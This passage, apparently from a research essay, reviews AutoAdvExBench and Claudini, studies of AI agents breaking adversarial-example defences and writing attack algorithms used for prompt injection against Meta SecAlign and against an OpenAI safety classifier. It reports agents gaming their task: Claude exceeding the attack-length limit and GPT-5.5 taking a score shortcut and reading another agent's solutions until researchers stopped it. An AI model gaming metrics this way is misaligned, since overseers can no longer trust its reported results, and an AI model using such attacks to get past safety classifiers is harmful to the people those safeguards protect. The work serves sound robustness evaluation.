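This threshold is convenient but crude. An attack that lowers a defence's accuracy from a claimed 80% to 50% refutes the claim but would usually not count as a break. No attack can be expected to break every defence, either. After years of attempts to lower it further, the accuracy of the adversarially trained model from 2018 is still 44.04% under attack, just over half its original 87.14%.

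General coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues therefore built an agent that works in four stages. It gets the defence running in a standard form, makes it differentiable, tries a single gradient step, and then extends this to PGD. The table includes later results from the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*.

| Model running the agent | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
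|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

A caption in the first version gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score as 9 of the 51 real defences, which would be nearly 18%. Success on tidy exercises was a poor guide to success on real code, since the newer Sonnet did better than the older one on one set and worse on the other.

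Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences running in the standard form, made 22 differentiable, found a useful gradient step for 13 and broke 11. Of its 40 failures, 20 came while it was getting the defence running and 9 while it was making the defence differentiable. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow software library, mostly because the models kept calling functions missing from that version. Failures to get code running are programming problems, and are weak evidence about whether a model can work out how to attack a defence.

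The later stages are closer to what Tramèr and colleagues had in mind. In one case, the agent got round a non-differentiable step by writing a gradient that summed the input pixels, which is useless for an attack. When a defence had obfuscated gradients that gave no useful direction, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found the right fix. Giving the models a published attack on the same defence did not help much.

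The benchmark's public list of attempts, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the best published scores date from 2025. Current models could probably score well above 37%, because coding agents have since improved greatly, especially at the kind of programming that caused half of the failures.

### Agents that write new attack algorithms

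*Claudini* (2026) had newer agents write a general algorithm for attacking language models, whereas the task in AutoAdvExBench was to alter pictures to fool one defence. Each agent received a library of more than 30 published white-box methods with their results. It then repeatedly wrote a variant, tested it with a fixed amount of computing power, and used the result to plan the next one.

In the main experiment, the agents practised on a harmless task, making three open models produce random strings of text. The researchers then used the finished algorithms for prompt injection against Meta SecAlign, the model trained to resist injections, which had not been used in the search. The table compares the agents. The loss was measured on one of the three open models with new target strings, and a lower loss means the model is closer to producing the required text.

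| Designer of the attack | Loss on new targets | Success against Meta SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.10 | 92% |
| GLM-5.1 | 3.64 | – |
| Best published methods, tuned automatically | 2.45 | 82% |

The last row is a fair baseline, because an ordinary tuning program ran 100 trials on each of the 25 best published methods. Claude Opus 4.6 beat the best of those 2,500 results with its sixth algorithm. The algorithms also transferred to an unrelated model on a new task, which is good evidence that the agents found better ways to search rather than just fitting their algorithms to the practice models. The injection test had just 50 cases, and its goal was only to make the model output a fixed word.

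In a second experiment, Claude attacked an open OpenAI model that judges whether messages are safe. Two independent runs produced attacks that succeeded on 75% and 80% of 40 new harmful requests, compared with 48% for the best published method.

The agents depended heavily on the library. When they started with only one well-known method and internet access, the lowest practice loss rose from 0.12 to 2.12 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 1.06 to 6.03 for GPT-5.5. Claude still found and used another published method online, so even this test doesn't show what it could do without earlier research. Most of the progress came from combining published methods and tuning their settings. The few new ideas were mainly about restarting searches that had got stuck.

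The agents also needed supervision. Late in one run, Claude began to improve its score by exceeding the length limit for the attack text and trying many random seeds, which did not help on new requests. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that gave an excellent score on the practice task, but the resulting algorithm did worse against Meta SecAlign than the tuned published methods. It also looked at the solutions of a Claude agent running on the same computers, and the researchers had to stop it and return it to an earlier point.

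### How much of the 2020 claim survives

Tramèr and colleagues were right that no fixed attack works on every defence, as the masked ensemble confirms for AutoAttack. Their stronger claim, that only people can adapt an attack, now looks doubtful. *Claudini* reports no fundamentally new algorithm among the agents' work, but Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences with known techniques, so an agent that is good at combining such techniques can probably do much of the same work.

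The direct evidence is still incomplete. *Claudini* attacked individual models with usable gradients, so its agents didn't have to recognise gradient masking or work out which part of a complicated defence mattered. AutoAdvExBench tests those skills, but its published results come from older models. Running current agents on its 51 real defences, with a library of earlier attacks, would test the 2020 claim much better. People would still have to state the threat model and check that the agent had respected it. A separate program to check the final images, like the one Zhang and colleagues adopted after their budget error, would catch some forms of cheating.

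*Claudini* proposes that every new defence should, as a minimum, withstand attacks from such agents. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a similar minimum test, and many designers then treated passing it as sufficient. Withstanding an agent is better evidence of robustness than withstanding AutoAttack, because an agent can try more kinds of attack, but it may still miss one that works.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

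Designers are well placed to use these tools because they have the code, the weights and the exact threat model, while someone attacking a commercial service usually can't compute gradients. The cost is also low, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence for the models in the first version of AutoAdvExBench. *Claudini* sees little potential for serious misuse, partly because its attacks need the target's gradients. That is less reassuring for models with published weights, since any attacker can compute their gradients.

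Finding a weakness helps a designer only if they can fix it, which can be hard. In the Go experiments, a new attacker could still beat the program after nine rounds of attack and retraining. A designer who keeps changing a defence until the tool stops finding attacks may also end up with one that hides its gradients from that tool, as the masked ensemble did. Reserving a different attack for the final test would reduce this risk.

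Attackers also have an advantage in timing when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can test the model only with the agents available before release, while attackers can use better ones later. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the search whenever a stronger agent appears and replace the defence if it fails.
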